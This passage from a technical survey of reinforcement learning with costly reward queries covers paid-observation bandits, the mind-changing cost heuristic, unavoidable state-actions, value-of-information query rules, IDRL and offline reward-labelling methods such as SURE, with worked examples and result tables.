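Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, gave the agent more freedom. In each round it pulls one arm, but it can see the reward of any number of arms at a cost of c each, including arms it did not pull. The rewards do not need to have fixed means. They can follow any sequence, even one designed to mislead the agent, and regret compares the agent's total with that of the best single arm in hindsight. Their algorithm has a worst-case regret on the order of

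(cK ln K)^(1/3) n^(2/3) + √(n ln K),

and they proved that only the logarithmic factors could be improved.

The exponent is still 2/3, even though an agent that can observe B while pulling A no longer gives up Δ for each observation. At the worst gap in the earlier example, Δ was only about 0.05 of a total cost of 1.05 per observation, so saving it makes little difference. The second term in the bound matters when c is very small, and it is the only term left at c = 0, where the agent can see every arm in every round.

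Regret can grow as n^(2/3) even without misleading rewards, since the coins in Tucker and colleagues' proof have fixed probabilities. An algorithm designed for the worst case may perform poorly on easier problems, but Tsuchiya and Ito's algorithm handles both. It matches the bound for arbitrary reward sequences, and its regret grows only with ln n when the reward distributions are fixed and one arm is best.

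In many tasks, the agent also sees information about each case before it acts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, assume that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of d such features, with different unknown weights for each arm. The agent can again pay to see any arm's reward. Their two algorithms have a worst-case regret of (cKd)^(1/3) n^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The agent has to learn Kd weights instead of K means, and Kd replaces K in the bound.

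A similar rate applies to choosing between language models. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that sends each incoming prompt to one of K models and can have only m of the responses evaluated, by people or by a stronger model. The choice matters because different models do best on different prompts. In a dataset of 183,000 prompts, the best of six models gave the winning answer only 32% of the time.

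Wei and colleagues' algorithm can request an evaluation of an earlier response as well as the latest one, which active RL does not allow. With a fixed budget of m evaluations, its regret is about dn√(K/m), not counting the cost of evaluations. If each evaluation instead costs c, the best choice of m gives a total of regret and evaluation costs on the order of (cKd²)^(1/3) n^(2/3). The dependence on n and c is the same as in active RL.

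### The mind-changing cost heuristic

An agent can't use these growth rates alone to decide whether to make its next query. If rewards are either 0 or 1, a computer could in principle find the optimal decision by working backwards from the last round through every possible record of successes and failures. But with K arms and n rounds, there are on the order of n^(2K) records, or about 10^16 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

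Krueger and colleagues proposed a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. It compares the cost of enough queries to change the agent's mind with the expected cost of committing to the wrong arm. The agent first estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the arm that looks best:

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 · minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1) · Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉}

Here Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has queried arm i, and Δ̂ᵢ is the estimated gap between arm i and the best-looking arm. The minimum is over the other arms, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The agent queries if and only if

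c · m̂ < α · R̂,

where R̂ is the regret it expects if it commits to the best-looking arm for all remaining rounds, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. As long as the condition holds, a standard bandit algorithm picks the arms. When it fails, the agent commits to the best-looking arm and never queries again.

The square in the formula makes sense if the estimates change like a random walk. To close the gap, arm i's total reward has to exceed the total implied by its current average by about (Tᵢ + 1) · Δ̂ᵢ, and a random walk typically needs on the order of x² steps to move a distance x.

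For example, suppose A looks better than B by 0.1, with c = 2, α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds left. After nine queries of B, m̂ is 2 × (10 × 0.1)² = 2, so changing the agent's mind would cost about 4. With so little data, the expected loss from committing to A might be 0.04 per round, or 400 in total. The right side of the condition is then 40, so the agent queries. If the estimated gap is still 0.1 after 49 queries of B, m̂ is 50 and changing the agent's mind would cost 100. The expected loss might now be only 0.008 per round, which makes the right side 8, so the agent stops. At c = 50, it would have stopped after nine queries, because two more would have cost 100.

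Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on arms that pay 0 or 1, with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other rules for when to query, and used the same algorithm to pick the arms each time:

- The knowledge gradient estimates the value of several queries in a row by treating the rewards as normally distributed.
- The 1/t rule queries in round t with probability 1/t, which comes to about ten queries in 10,000 rounds.
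- The single-arm rule stops querying once the bandit algorithm selects only one arm.

The 1/t rule and the single-arm rule sometimes did badly because they ignore the query cost. The mind-changing heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

Another test, with c = 2, used six arms, one with a success rate of 70%, one with 50% and four with 40%. It compared the heuristic with a rule that stopped querying after a fixed number of rounds. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of α than the fixed rule was to the choice of stopping time, which is useful because a designer wouldn't know the best stopping time beforehand.

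Tucker and colleagues later compared the heuristic with their own rule, Delta Max Regret, which queries when one more observation would lower an upper bound on the remaining regret by more than c. Considering only the next query usually makes an agent stop querying too early. Delta Max Regret also considers only the next query, but it gives that query some value even if the result can't change which arm looks best, because every observation narrows the confidence intervals used to compute the upper bound.

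Neither the mind-changing heuristic nor Delta Max Regret was always better in tests on two arms with c = 1 and horizons of 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. The mind-changing heuristic committed to an arm earlier and was much more likely to choose the wrong one. Such mistakes add little regret when the gap between the arms' mean rewards is small and the horizon is short, so the heuristic did well in those cases. Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons.

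In their supplementary material, Tucker and colleagues varied the query cost from 0.01 to 100. The mind-changing heuristic did worse than Worth-it-Width and querying a fixed number of times when the cost was 1 or less, and better when it was higher. The heuristic also outperformed Schulze and Evans's planning algorithm on bandits with at most 40 rounds. The planning algorithm did no better than chance until the horizon reached about 15 rounds, while the heuristic did well at shorter horizons. The heuristic also needs far less computation.

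## State-actions that no policy can avoid

The second feature that Krueger and colleagues identify is that some state-actions in a decision process, such as the examination at admission, occur under every policy. An agent can therefore ignore their rewards. In a bandit with several arms, by contrast, the agent can avoid any one arm, so every arm's reward could matter to its choice.

### Why the reward cancels

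The visit frequency of a state-action under a policy is the expected number of times the policy meets it in an episode. In a task with discounting, a visit after t steps counts as γ^t instead of 1. Suppose 30% of the patients who receive B spend a night under observation. Three policies for the hospital then have these visit frequencies:

| State-action | Always A | B, then early discharge | B, then longer stay |
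|---|---|---|---|
| Admission: examination | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ward: give A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ward: give B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Observation: early discharge | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Observation: longer stay | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

To get a policy's expected return, multiply each frequency by the mean reward of that state-action and add up the results. In symbols,

J(π) = sum over all (s, a) of d_π(s, a) · R(s, a),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, d_π(s, a) is the visit frequency of action a in state s, and R(s, a) is its mean reward. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this splits the calculation into two steps. The step from the policy to its frequencies doesn't involve the rewards at all, and the step from frequencies to return is linear in the rewards.

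The difference between two policies π and π′ is therefore

J(π) − J(π′) = sum over all (s, a) of [d_π(s, a) − d_π′(s, a)] · R(s, a).

If two policies meet a state-action equally often, its reward cancels when their returns are compared, however large it is. A state-action is unavoidable if its frequency is the same under every policy, so its reward cancels in every comparison. For example, suppose the unavoidable examination has mean reward x and an early discharge has mean reward e. "Always A" returns x + 0.6, and "B, then early discharge" returns x + 0.8 + 0.3e. The second is better by 0.2 + 0.3e, whether x is −0.01 or −100.

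*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) notes that knowledge which doesn't change an agent's policy doesn't change its future rewards. Learning x can't change the policy, so the value of information is zero and a query loses exactly c. This holds for any horizon and any positive query cost, and no number of queries about x would help. By contrast, the one-step rule for bandits sometimes assigns zero value to a query that would be useful as the first of several.

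The condition is also necessary. If two policies visit a state-action with different frequencies, some value of its reward makes the first policy better and some other value makes the second better. An agent that can't rule out either value has a reason to learn the reward.

The name "unavoidable" is slightly misleading, because a state-action can qualify without occurring in every episode. If one patient in ten arrives unconscious and needs a scan, the scan has a frequency of 0.1 under every policy, so its reward cancels when policies are compared. But an action that every policy takes exactly once may not qualify if the task discounts rewards. Suppose every patient has a final check-up, and the doctor chooses when. With γ = 0.9, a check-up after two steps has a discounted frequency of 0.81, and one after five steps has 0.59. Its reward therefore affects the choice of policy, because an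 unpleasant check-up reduces the return less if it comes later.

### A forced position with a free move

Krueger and colleagues illustrate unavoidable state-actions with the starting board in chess. Every game visits that board, but White can choose any of 20 legal first moves. A policy that always opens with the same move plays it with frequency 1 and the other 19 with frequency 0.

In chess, the starting position's reward would cancel when comparing policies if rewards depended only on the position. In active RL, the reward also depends on the move, so none of the rewards for the 20 opening moves cancels. An agent that never queried at the starting position because it is unavoidable would never find out which opening is best. In general, a reachable state-action is unavoidable only if its state offers no other action.

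A chess position may occur more than once in a game, since both players can bring a knight out and then put it back. How often this happens depends on the policy. The example works if the state also records the number of moves played.

White makes exactly one first move per game, so anything the 20 rewards have in common cancels, even though the individual rewards don't. In the hospital, if A and B are injections that patients dislike equally, the doctors don't need to know how much. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which two reward functions rank all policies the same way. One permitted change is potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state, then adds the next state's discounted number to every reward and subtracts the current state's number. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a short proof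 that these additions cancel along any endless path, except for the first state's number, which the policy doesn't affect.

An agent can therefore leave much more than the unavoidable rewards unknown and still find the best policy. In the injection example, however, the doctors don't need fewer queries as a result. Each query shows the whole reward of one treatment, including the shared part, so they still have to query both A and B to learn the difference.

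### Late Fork and Early Fork

Schulze and Evans designed two small problems that differ only in where the agent makes its choice. Every action is deterministic, and only one state, the fork, offers two actions. In Late Fork, the agent reaches the fork after a series of forced steps. In Early Fork, it starts at the fork and then follows the branch it chose.

Suppose a Late Fork has five forced steps followed by a choice between two actions, and three queries per state-action give a good enough estimate. With c = 0.5, querying all seven state-actions costs 7 × 3 × 0.5 = 10.5. Querying only the two at the fork costs 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, and the agent chooses equally well. This takes six episodes, since the agent can try only one of the two actions in each episode. Querying at every step of those six episodes would cost 18.

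These savings are large compared with the rewards. In Schulze and Evans's versions, the agent can earn at most 1 per episode, so the 7.5 it saves by not querying on the forced steps is at least as much as it could earn in seven and a half episodes of perfect play. On a short Late Fork, their planning algorithm mostly found the right pattern, querying at the fork and not on the forced steps.

In Early Fork, the agent also has only one action available at every step after the first. But a policy can avoid the steps on one branch by choosing the other, so the frequency of each step is 1 or 0 depending on the first choice. The return from that choice is the sum of the rewards along the branch, so every reward affects which branch is better. With two branches of five steps each, querying every state-action three times at 0.5 per query costs 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15.

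Even that gives a less reliable answer than spending 3 in Late Fork, because the estimated difference between the branches now contains ten errors instead of two. If all rewards are equally noisy, the agent needs five times as many queries per state-action to make the comparison as precise, or 150 queries at a cost of 75. Both problems offer one choice between two options, but the choice can cost 25 times as much to get right when it comes early.

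### When an unavoidable reward matters after all

The reward of an unavoidable state-action cancels when policies are compared, but querying it has zero value only if it reveals nothing about other rewards. If rewards are correlated, an unavoidable state-action can be the best one to query. Suppose the examination includes a small dose of B, and patients' reactions show how well B works. Suppose also that knowing B's reward is worth 0.09 per patient, as in the earlier two-arm example. The doctors can then query the examination instead of B. The only cost is c, because no patient has to receive the treatment that looks worse, and the doctors learn the answer in time to treat the same patient. At c = 0.5, querying the examination is worthwhile with at least 6 patients, while querying B itself is worthwhile only with at least 8.

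An agent that doesn't know the transition function can't compute visit frequencies, but it may not need the whole function. In one of Schulze and Evans's tests on Late Fork, the agent knows which actions each state offers but not where they lead. This is enough to determine that the forced steps are unavoidable. An agent without this knowledge can gain it by acting, without making any queries.

The transition function can also change. If the hospital makes the examination optional, its reward begins to matter, and doctors who sensibly never queried it know nothing about it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, when rewards may depend on the next state, data sufficient to find the best policy in one environment can leave the expected rewards in another completely undetermined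 wherever the transitions differ.

An option to quit has a similar effect, because it adds policies that skip the forced steps. Suppose the agent in Late Fork may decline to play and receive 0. The better choice at the fork gives a reward of 0.8, and the forced steps give a total of either −2 or 1, with equal probability. An agent that doesn't know the total expects 0.3 per episode, so it plays. An agent that knows the total plays only when it is 1, and expects 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 per episode. Information about the forced steps is now worth 0.6 per episode, although it still doesn't affect which way the agent should turn at the fork.

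Finally, the formula for J(π) covers only expected return. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) introduces it under the heading of risk-neutral reinforcement learning. Under other objectives, a forced reward can affect which option is best even though it adds equally to all of them. Suppose an agent must maximise its chance of a total of at least 1, and the fork offers either a certain 0.5 or an even chance of 0.9 or nothing. If the forced steps give 0.5, the agent should take the certain option, which always reaches the target. If they give only 0.2, the certain option always falls short, so the agent should gamble.

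### State-actions that are hard to avoid

Few state-actions have exactly the same frequency under every policy, but many have nearly the same. A state-action's reward affects the comparison between two policies in proportion to the difference in its frequency, so a small difference makes learning the reward less valuable but not worthless. Krueger and colleagues write that an agent should never query state-actions that are unavoidable or hard to avoid, but "never" is too strong for those that are only hard to avoid.

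For example, suppose policy P reaches a state-action in every episode and policy Q reaches it in 95% of episodes. The state-action's reward is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and under current beliefs P's expected return is 0.02 higher per episode. If the reward turns out to be −1, Q is better by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 per episode. Knowing the reward is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 per episode. A query that reveals the reward is worthwhile if at least 34 episodes remain when c = 0.5, or at least 667 when c = 10. If P's advantage were more than 0.05, the query would be worthless however many episodes remained, because neither reward would make Q better.

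Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used visit frequencies to choose questions for a person who knows the rewards. Their program can ask "Is this reward at least b?" about any state-action without visiting it. It uses the answers to keep an upper and a lower limit for each reward, then finds the policy with the smallest worst-case loss and the rival policy that would beat it by the most. For each state-action, it multiplies the gap between the limits by the visit frequency under whichever of the two policies visits it more often. It then asks about the state-action with the largest product.

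One test of this method used a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-actions. The worst-case loss fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the state-actions. When the program instead planned for the highest worst-case return, its questions covered 68%. On smaller random problems, the method found the best policy while about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained.

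However, their formula uses how often either policy visits a state-action, whereas the loss depends on the difference between the two frequencies. The formula would give an unavoidable state-action a high priority because both policies visit it often, even though learning its reward could not reduce the loss. Weighting by the difference in frequency would give it a priority of zero. The test problems could not reveal this flaw because every state offered several actions, so no state-action was unavoidable.

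### How many queries for each state-action

Krueger and colleagues built algorithms for agents that know the transition function but not the rewards. Their agents choose actions by Thompson sampling, drawing a new sample at the start of each episode, and a separate rule decides when to query. The simplest rule is to query each state-action the first N times the agent visits it, but N is hard to choose.

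Simulated Query Rollout chooses N by drawing possible environments from the agent's beliefs, simulating all the episodes with each candidate value of N, and picking the value with the best average result. This takes so much computation that it can compare only a few candidates. A second version needs less computation because it assumes that the simulated agent learns the queried rewards without having to visit the states. The agent can therefore rerun the simulation before every episode and adjust N to the number of episodes left. Both versions still use a single N for all states, so they use as many queries on an unavoidable state-action as on one the agent could avoid.

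The other method estimates the value of information separately for each state-action. It compares the policies of two imaginary agents, one that knows R(s, a) and one that doesn't:

VOI = expected value of [return of the informed policy − return of the ignorant policy].

The average is over the environments that the real agent considers possible. There are two versions:

- **Greedy VOI.** The ignorant agent has the real agent's present beliefs, and the informed agent also knows R(s, a).
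- **Omniscient VOI.** The ignorant agent knows every reward except R(s, a), and the informed agent knows them all.

If beliefs about different rewards are independent, both versions give an unavoidable state-action a value of zero, because the two imaginary agents choose equally good policies.

Greedy and omniscient VOI can disagree elsewhere. Suppose one branch of an Early Fork has two rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the other branch has a known total reward of 1.6. The first branch is better only if both its rewards are 1, which has a probability of 1/4 and gives a gain of 0.4, so learning both rewards is worth 0.1 per episode. Greedy VOI is zero for each reward because finding that one of them is 1 raises the branch's expected total only to 1.5, so an agent that relied on greedy VOI would never query. Omniscient VOI is 0.1 for each reward, which counts the value of the pair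 twice. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions the problem with greedy VOI as the main limitation of an earlier method by Dearden and colleagues, which also considers one piece of information at a time.

The agent then queries a state-action up to N(s, a) times, where

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c.

Here E is the number of episodes left, and k sets how eager the agent is to query. With a VOI of 0.1, 100 episodes left, c = 0.5 and k = 1, the limit is 20 queries. These would cost 10, which is what perfect knowledge of the reward would be worth over 100 episodes. Setting k = 1 therefore lets the agent spend as much on queries as perfect knowledge would be worth. Hay and colleagues showed that, for a single decision, an optimal agent's expected spending never exceeds this value, so k = 1 is better used as a maximum than as a target.

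The rule overestimates the value of a query in two other ways. It uses the value of knowing the reward exactly, although each query shows only one noisy sample. It also ignores what the agent gives up to get to a hard-to-reach state.

### Experiments on three small environments

Krueger and colleagues compared these methods over 4,096 episodes, with query costs of 1 and 10, in three environments:

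- The "long-Y" is a path of length 10 that splits in two at the end, much like Late Fork. Rewards belong to states, and only the two states at the tips are worth querying.
- The chain, also of length 10, has a reward only at the far end.
- The gridworld has 4 × 4 squares, with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

The chain comes from *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016). At each step the agent can go left or right, and only a policy that goes right every time earns any reward. The number of episodes that an inefficient explorer needs doubles with each extra step, so ten extra steps multiply it by 1,024.

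For comparison, Krueger and colleagues included agents that never queried and agents with a fixed allowance of 25 queries per state-action. They chose 25 by hand after earlier experiments, which a designer usually couldn't do in a real application. The agents' initial beliefs about each reward were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The agents also assumed that observation noise had a variance of 1, so 25 queries reduced the standard error of an estimate to about 0.2.

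The value-of-information methods did better on the long-Y environment because they didn't query the unavoidable states. If nine states come before the split, skipping 25 queries of each would save 225 at c = 1 and 2,250 at c = 10. But Krueger and colleagues designed this environment to have many unavoidable states, so the result confirms that the methods can recognise such states but provides little evidence of how often that ability is useful.

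The methods based on simulated rollouts did better on the chain, and the gridworld results were similar. Every state in the chain offers a choice, so there were no unavoidable state-actions to skip. The value-of-information methods earned more reward than the other methods, but they made so many queries that they did worse after query costs were subtracted. Krueger and colleagues set k = 1 and suggest that a smaller value might help, which makes sense if k = 1 lets an agent spend as much on queries as the information is worth.

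These methods also made relatively few of their queries in the early episodes, when the information would have been useful for longest, probably because they estimated the VOI from a single randomly drawn environment per episode. In the earlier example with two unknown rewards, three out of four draws give an Omniscient VOI of zero and the fourth gives 0.4. With 100 episodes left and c = 0.5, the limit N(s, a) then jumps between 0 and 80 instead of staying at 20, and in most episodes the agent doesn't query at all. Krueger and colleagues expect that drawing more environments or using confidence bounds would lead to earlier queries.

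At c = 10, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic initial beliefs. The query cost alone would make it hard to profit from the chain. There are about 20 state-actions, so querying each one 25 times would cost about 5,000. If the reward at the end were 1, an agent that went right at every step of all 4,096 episodes would earn only 4,096.

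## Queries that tell good policies apart

An agent can ignore more than the unavoidable state-actions, because it can often rule out most policies early and then only has to compare the rest. Once every policy that could still be optimal visits a state-action equally often, its reward no longer affects the choice between them.

In the hospital, suppose the doctors already know that B's mean reward exceeds A's by at least 0.1, and that the rewards for both kinds of discharge lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Only 30% of patients on B spend a night under observation, so the discharge decision can lower B's return by at most 0.03, and the doctors can rule out A. The two remaining policies both give B to every patient, so B's exact reward cancels when the doctors compare them, even though B is avoidable. Only the rewards for the two kinds of discharge can still affect their choice.

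### Information Directed Reward Learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) introduces IDRL, an algorithm based on this idea. Its setting allows more kinds of query than active RL. The agent can ask an expert to rate any state or a whole clip of behaviour, or to compare two states or two clips, without having to visit the states first. No fixed amount is subtracted from the reward for each query. The aim is to find a good final policy with as few queries as possible, and rewards earned during learning don't count.

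IDRL repeats four steps:

1. Draw a reward function at random from the agent's current beliefs and compute the best policy for it. Do this several times to get a set of candidate policies.
2. For each pair of candidates, work out how uncertain the difference between their expected returns is. Pick the pair with the most uncertain difference.
3. Among the available queries, choose the one that should tell the agent most about this difference.
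4. Ask the expert and update the beliefs.

The first step is Thompson sampling, but here it only supplies the candidates, and a separate rule picks the query.

If the agent's beliefs about the rewards are normally distributed, the second step amounts to finding the difference with the largest variance. For independent beliefs, this variance is

sum over all states s of [f₁(s) − f₂(s)]² · σ²(s),

where f₁(s) and f₂(s) are the visit frequencies of state s under the two policies, and σ²(s) is the variance of the agent's belief about its reward. If both policies visit a state equally often, its term is zero and, unlike Regan and Boutilier's method, IDRL has no reason to ask about it. If one policy visits a state in every episode and the other in 95% of episodes, the state's term is 0.05² = 0.0025 times σ²(s), or 1/400 of what it would be if the second policy never went there.

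Lindner and colleagues considered a more direct criterion, choosing the query that gives the most information about which policy is optimal. They rejected it because the agent would have to track a probability for every possible policy, which is usually impractical. It would also waste queries distinguishing policies with nearly equal returns, where a wrong choice hardly matters. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses this type of criterion for single decisions. The agent asks people about the actions whose optimality is most uncertain. This sped up learning in most of the paper's tests, but the agent also sees ordinary rewards without having to request them.

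### Two queries instead of four

Lindner and colleagues illustrate IDRL with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can make only four moves, walls block some paths, and more food is always better. The four items are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes each one, but it can ask for ratings.

Only two routes could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so they differ only in whether the robot brings the apple or the corn. If the robot's belief about each rating has a variance of 1, the difference in value between the routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and a rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. Ratings of the cherry and the pear would leave it at 2. A method that tries to learn all the ratings equally well would ask about all four items, while IDRL needs two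 queries. If the robot could ask whether the person prefers the apple or the corn, one query would be enough.

The robot could avoid the cherry by wandering about and collecting nothing. The cherry's rating is irrelevant only because the robot knows from the start that more food is better, which rules out the routes that leave the cherry behind.

IDRL only chooses which query to make next. An agent in active RL would also have to decide whether the query is worth its cost. Suppose the robot expects the person to like the apple and the corn equally, and its beliefs are normally distributed. Knowing one rating exactly is then worth about 0.40 per meal, and knowing both about 0.56. If each query costs c = 0.5, asking for one rating is worthwhile if at least two meals remain. The second rating adds only about 0.17 per meal, so planning to ask for both is better than planning to ask for one only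 if at least four meals remain.

Query costs can make even a shared reward relevant. Suppose a safe option yields 0.6 per episode. Two risky options begin with the same step, after which one yields 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The shared step has a reward of either 0 or −0.3, with equal probability. The best policy is always one of the risky ones, because the better one yields a total of 1 or 0.7, both more than 0.6, so IDRL would never query the shared step.

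Suppose the agent needs ten queries to tell the risky options apart, at a total cost of 5, and has 20 episodes left. The answer is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 if the shared step is free, but only 0.1 × 20 = 2 if it costs 0.3. The two cases are equally likely, so the agent breaks even on average. If it first pays 0.5 to learn the cost of the shared step, it can make the other ten queries only when they are worthwhile, for an expected profit of 0.5 × (8 − 5) − 0.5 = 1. The shared reward is therefore worth querying even though it doesn't affect which policy is best.

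### How well IDRL worked

In all of Lindner and colleagues' experiments, a program answered the queries using a reward function hidden from the agent. The clearest results come from two tasks in which a simulated robot must move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the final policy's regret after 20 ratings of short clips. Regret here is the shortfall in return, excluding query costs.

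| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Queries most informative about the rewards | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates computed once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing queries to learn the rewards as accurately as possible was no better than choosing them at random. IDRL produced much better policies, although its estimate of the reward function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. It first queried clips near the starting position, then clips from other parts of the corridor as the learned policy began to move. The other methods spread their queries over the whole corridor.

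Much of IDRL's benefit depends on updating the candidate policies. With a fixed set, it keeps comparing policies that the ratings have already made implausible. But each update requires solving the task again for new reward functions. A run with 20 updates took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. IDRL therefore makes sense only when expert time is much more expensive than computer time.

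The results were more mixed in other tests. IDRL needed fewer queries than the alternatives in small grid worlds, but in a simple driving task it was only slightly better than a method that reduces uncertainty about the rewards. Lindner and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on eight standard movement tasks, using 1,400 comparisons between clips. It learned faster on average and did clearly better on some tasks, such as a hopping robot. It did worse than random queries on a few others, including the running robot HalfCheetah.

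### When accuracy everywhere is the right aim

IDRL chooses queries to find a good policy in one environment. If the walls move and the pear comes within reach, the robot that asked only about the apple and the corn won't have learned the pear's reward. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function for other environments. They suggest choosing queries for a range of environments instead.

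This matters less if the robot can ask again later. If the ratings are exact and the robot remembers them, it never needs more than four queries in total, however often the walls move. Asking about everything at the start is better if the person won't be available later or the robot has to act before an answer could arrive.

Developers of language models often face this kind of problem. They train a reward model on people's comparisons between responses, then use it to score new responses. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) argue in *Active Reward Modeling* that a good set of comparisons should cover the range of possible responses broadly and favour pairs whose rewards differ moderately. The reward model must stay useful as the language model changes during training, so developers can't limit the comparisons to a few policies known in advance.

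### Choosing labels in a fixed dataset

IDRL can ask about situations that the agent generates as it learns. Chaudhari and colleagues instead start with a fixed dataset of states, actions and next states, without rewards, and the agent can't collect more data. They choose a certain number of states to label with rewards, then train a policy on the result.

They used ten environments. Six are small: a graph, a tree, a walk along a cliff, a slippery frozen lake, and two versions, with and without traps, of a pair of rooms joined by a doorway. The other four are simplified video games. In most experiments, the policy that collected the data followed an expert half the time and acted at random otherwise. The table shows the average return in four of the small environments when 30% of states have labels.

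| How the states were chosen | Graph | Tree | Cliff | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 10.3 | −1,275 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to visits in the data | 5.9 | 11.8 | −463 | 0.1 |
| Guided | 5.8 | 12.8 | −370 | 0.1 |
| Best possible set | 8.0 | 17.8 | −84 | 1.0 |

The guided method begins with frequently visited states and gradually shifts to those that lead directly to the state with the highest estimated value. It usually did well at larger budgets, but no method was best everywhere. In Breakout, one of the video games, it averaged 17.4 points with 45% of states labelled, compared with about 17.8 when all were labelled.

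The choice of labels can greatly affect the return. In the tree, the best possible set of 10% of the labels gave a return of 17.1, while the guided method reached only 8.0 with the same number. But Chaudhari and colleagues found the best sets by training policies on many sets of labels and measuring each policy's true return. In most applications, that would require the very feedback that is scarce.

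The best sets tended to include states on good routes, states from which an agent can recover after a slip, and states with large penalties. Chaudhari and colleagues also recommend labelling chokepoints early, such as the doorway between the two rooms. The advice to ignore unavoidable state-actions doesn't rule this out, because a policy can avoid the doorway by staying in the first room. If going through the doorway gave a reward of −2 and the goal gave only 1, staying would be better. Once the agent knows that the trip is worthwhile, the doorway's reward cancels like the cherry's if every good route crosses the doorway at the same point in the episode.

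The value of a label also depends on what the learning algorithm does without one. In the main experiments, it treats every missing reward as zero. Every reward in the two rooms is zero except for the 1 at the goal, so a label on the doorway changes nothing. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that, under this rule, only states with non-zero rewards need labels.

Their explanation that random labelling succeeds in the two rooms because it is more likely to include chokepoints is therefore doubtful. A simpler explanation is that it is more likely to include a label near the goal. If labelling either of two squares next to the goal were enough, random labelling would succeed 19%, 51%, 75%, 91% and 99% of the time at budgets of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The observed average returns at those budgets were 0.26, 0.53, 0.72, 0.91 and 0.99.

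Chaudhari and colleagues tried a second learning rule, under which the doorway does need a label. This rule gives unlabelled states no value and copies the data-collecting policy there, so information about the goal can't pass backwards through an unlabelled doorway, even though the doorway's own reward is zero. With half the states labelled at random, the average return in the two rooms was 0.72 under the first rule and 0.04 under the second.

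Zero-filling also explains why penalty states need labels. An unlabelled trap appears to have a reward of zero, like any harmless square. On the cliff, where every step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100, labelling safe squares can do harm, because it lowers their apparent reward to −1 while unlabelled squares at the edge still appear to have a reward of zero. This is probably why random labelling did slightly worse with 30% of states labelled than with 10%. An unavoidable state-action needs no label, even if it carries a penalty, because filling in the wrong reward there changes every policy's return by the same amount.

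When Chaudhari and colleagues chose states in proportion to how often the latest learned policy visited them, the return on the cliff with 30% of labels rose from −463 to −93, close to the best possible −84. This didn't help in the two rooms, because a policy that never reaches the goal doesn't lead to labels near it. Heo et al. (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, describe a similar danger when agents learn from comparisons. If all the queries match the current policy, the reward estimate can overfit to early feedback. They counter this by periodically resetting the estimate. IDRL reduces the risk of overfitting by comparing several plausible policies.

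### SURE

Zero-filling makes no use of what one label implies about similar states. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, instead fit a reward model to the labels and use it to estimate the missing rewards. Their method, SURE, chooses the labels in rounds:

1. Fit a cautious reward model, which subtracts a margin wherever it is uncertain, and train a policy on the estimated rewards.
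2. Take the state-actions with the highest estimated values as temporary targets.
3. Give each unlabelled state-action a weight ρ, which is higher if the current policy tends to lead from there to the targets. Part of ρ reflects how common the state-action is in the data, as a safeguard against poor early estimates.
4. Label the state-actions with the highest ρ · σ²/(1 + σ²), where σ measures the reward model's uncertainty.

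A state therefore has priority for labeling if its reward is uncertain and a good policy is likely to visit it. Zhang and colleagues compared SURE with several alternatives, including a version of IDRL adapted to fixed datasets. The table shows the percentage of states each method had to label to reach 95% of the return achieved when all states are labeled, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
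|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| IDRL, adapted | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Leads to targets only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

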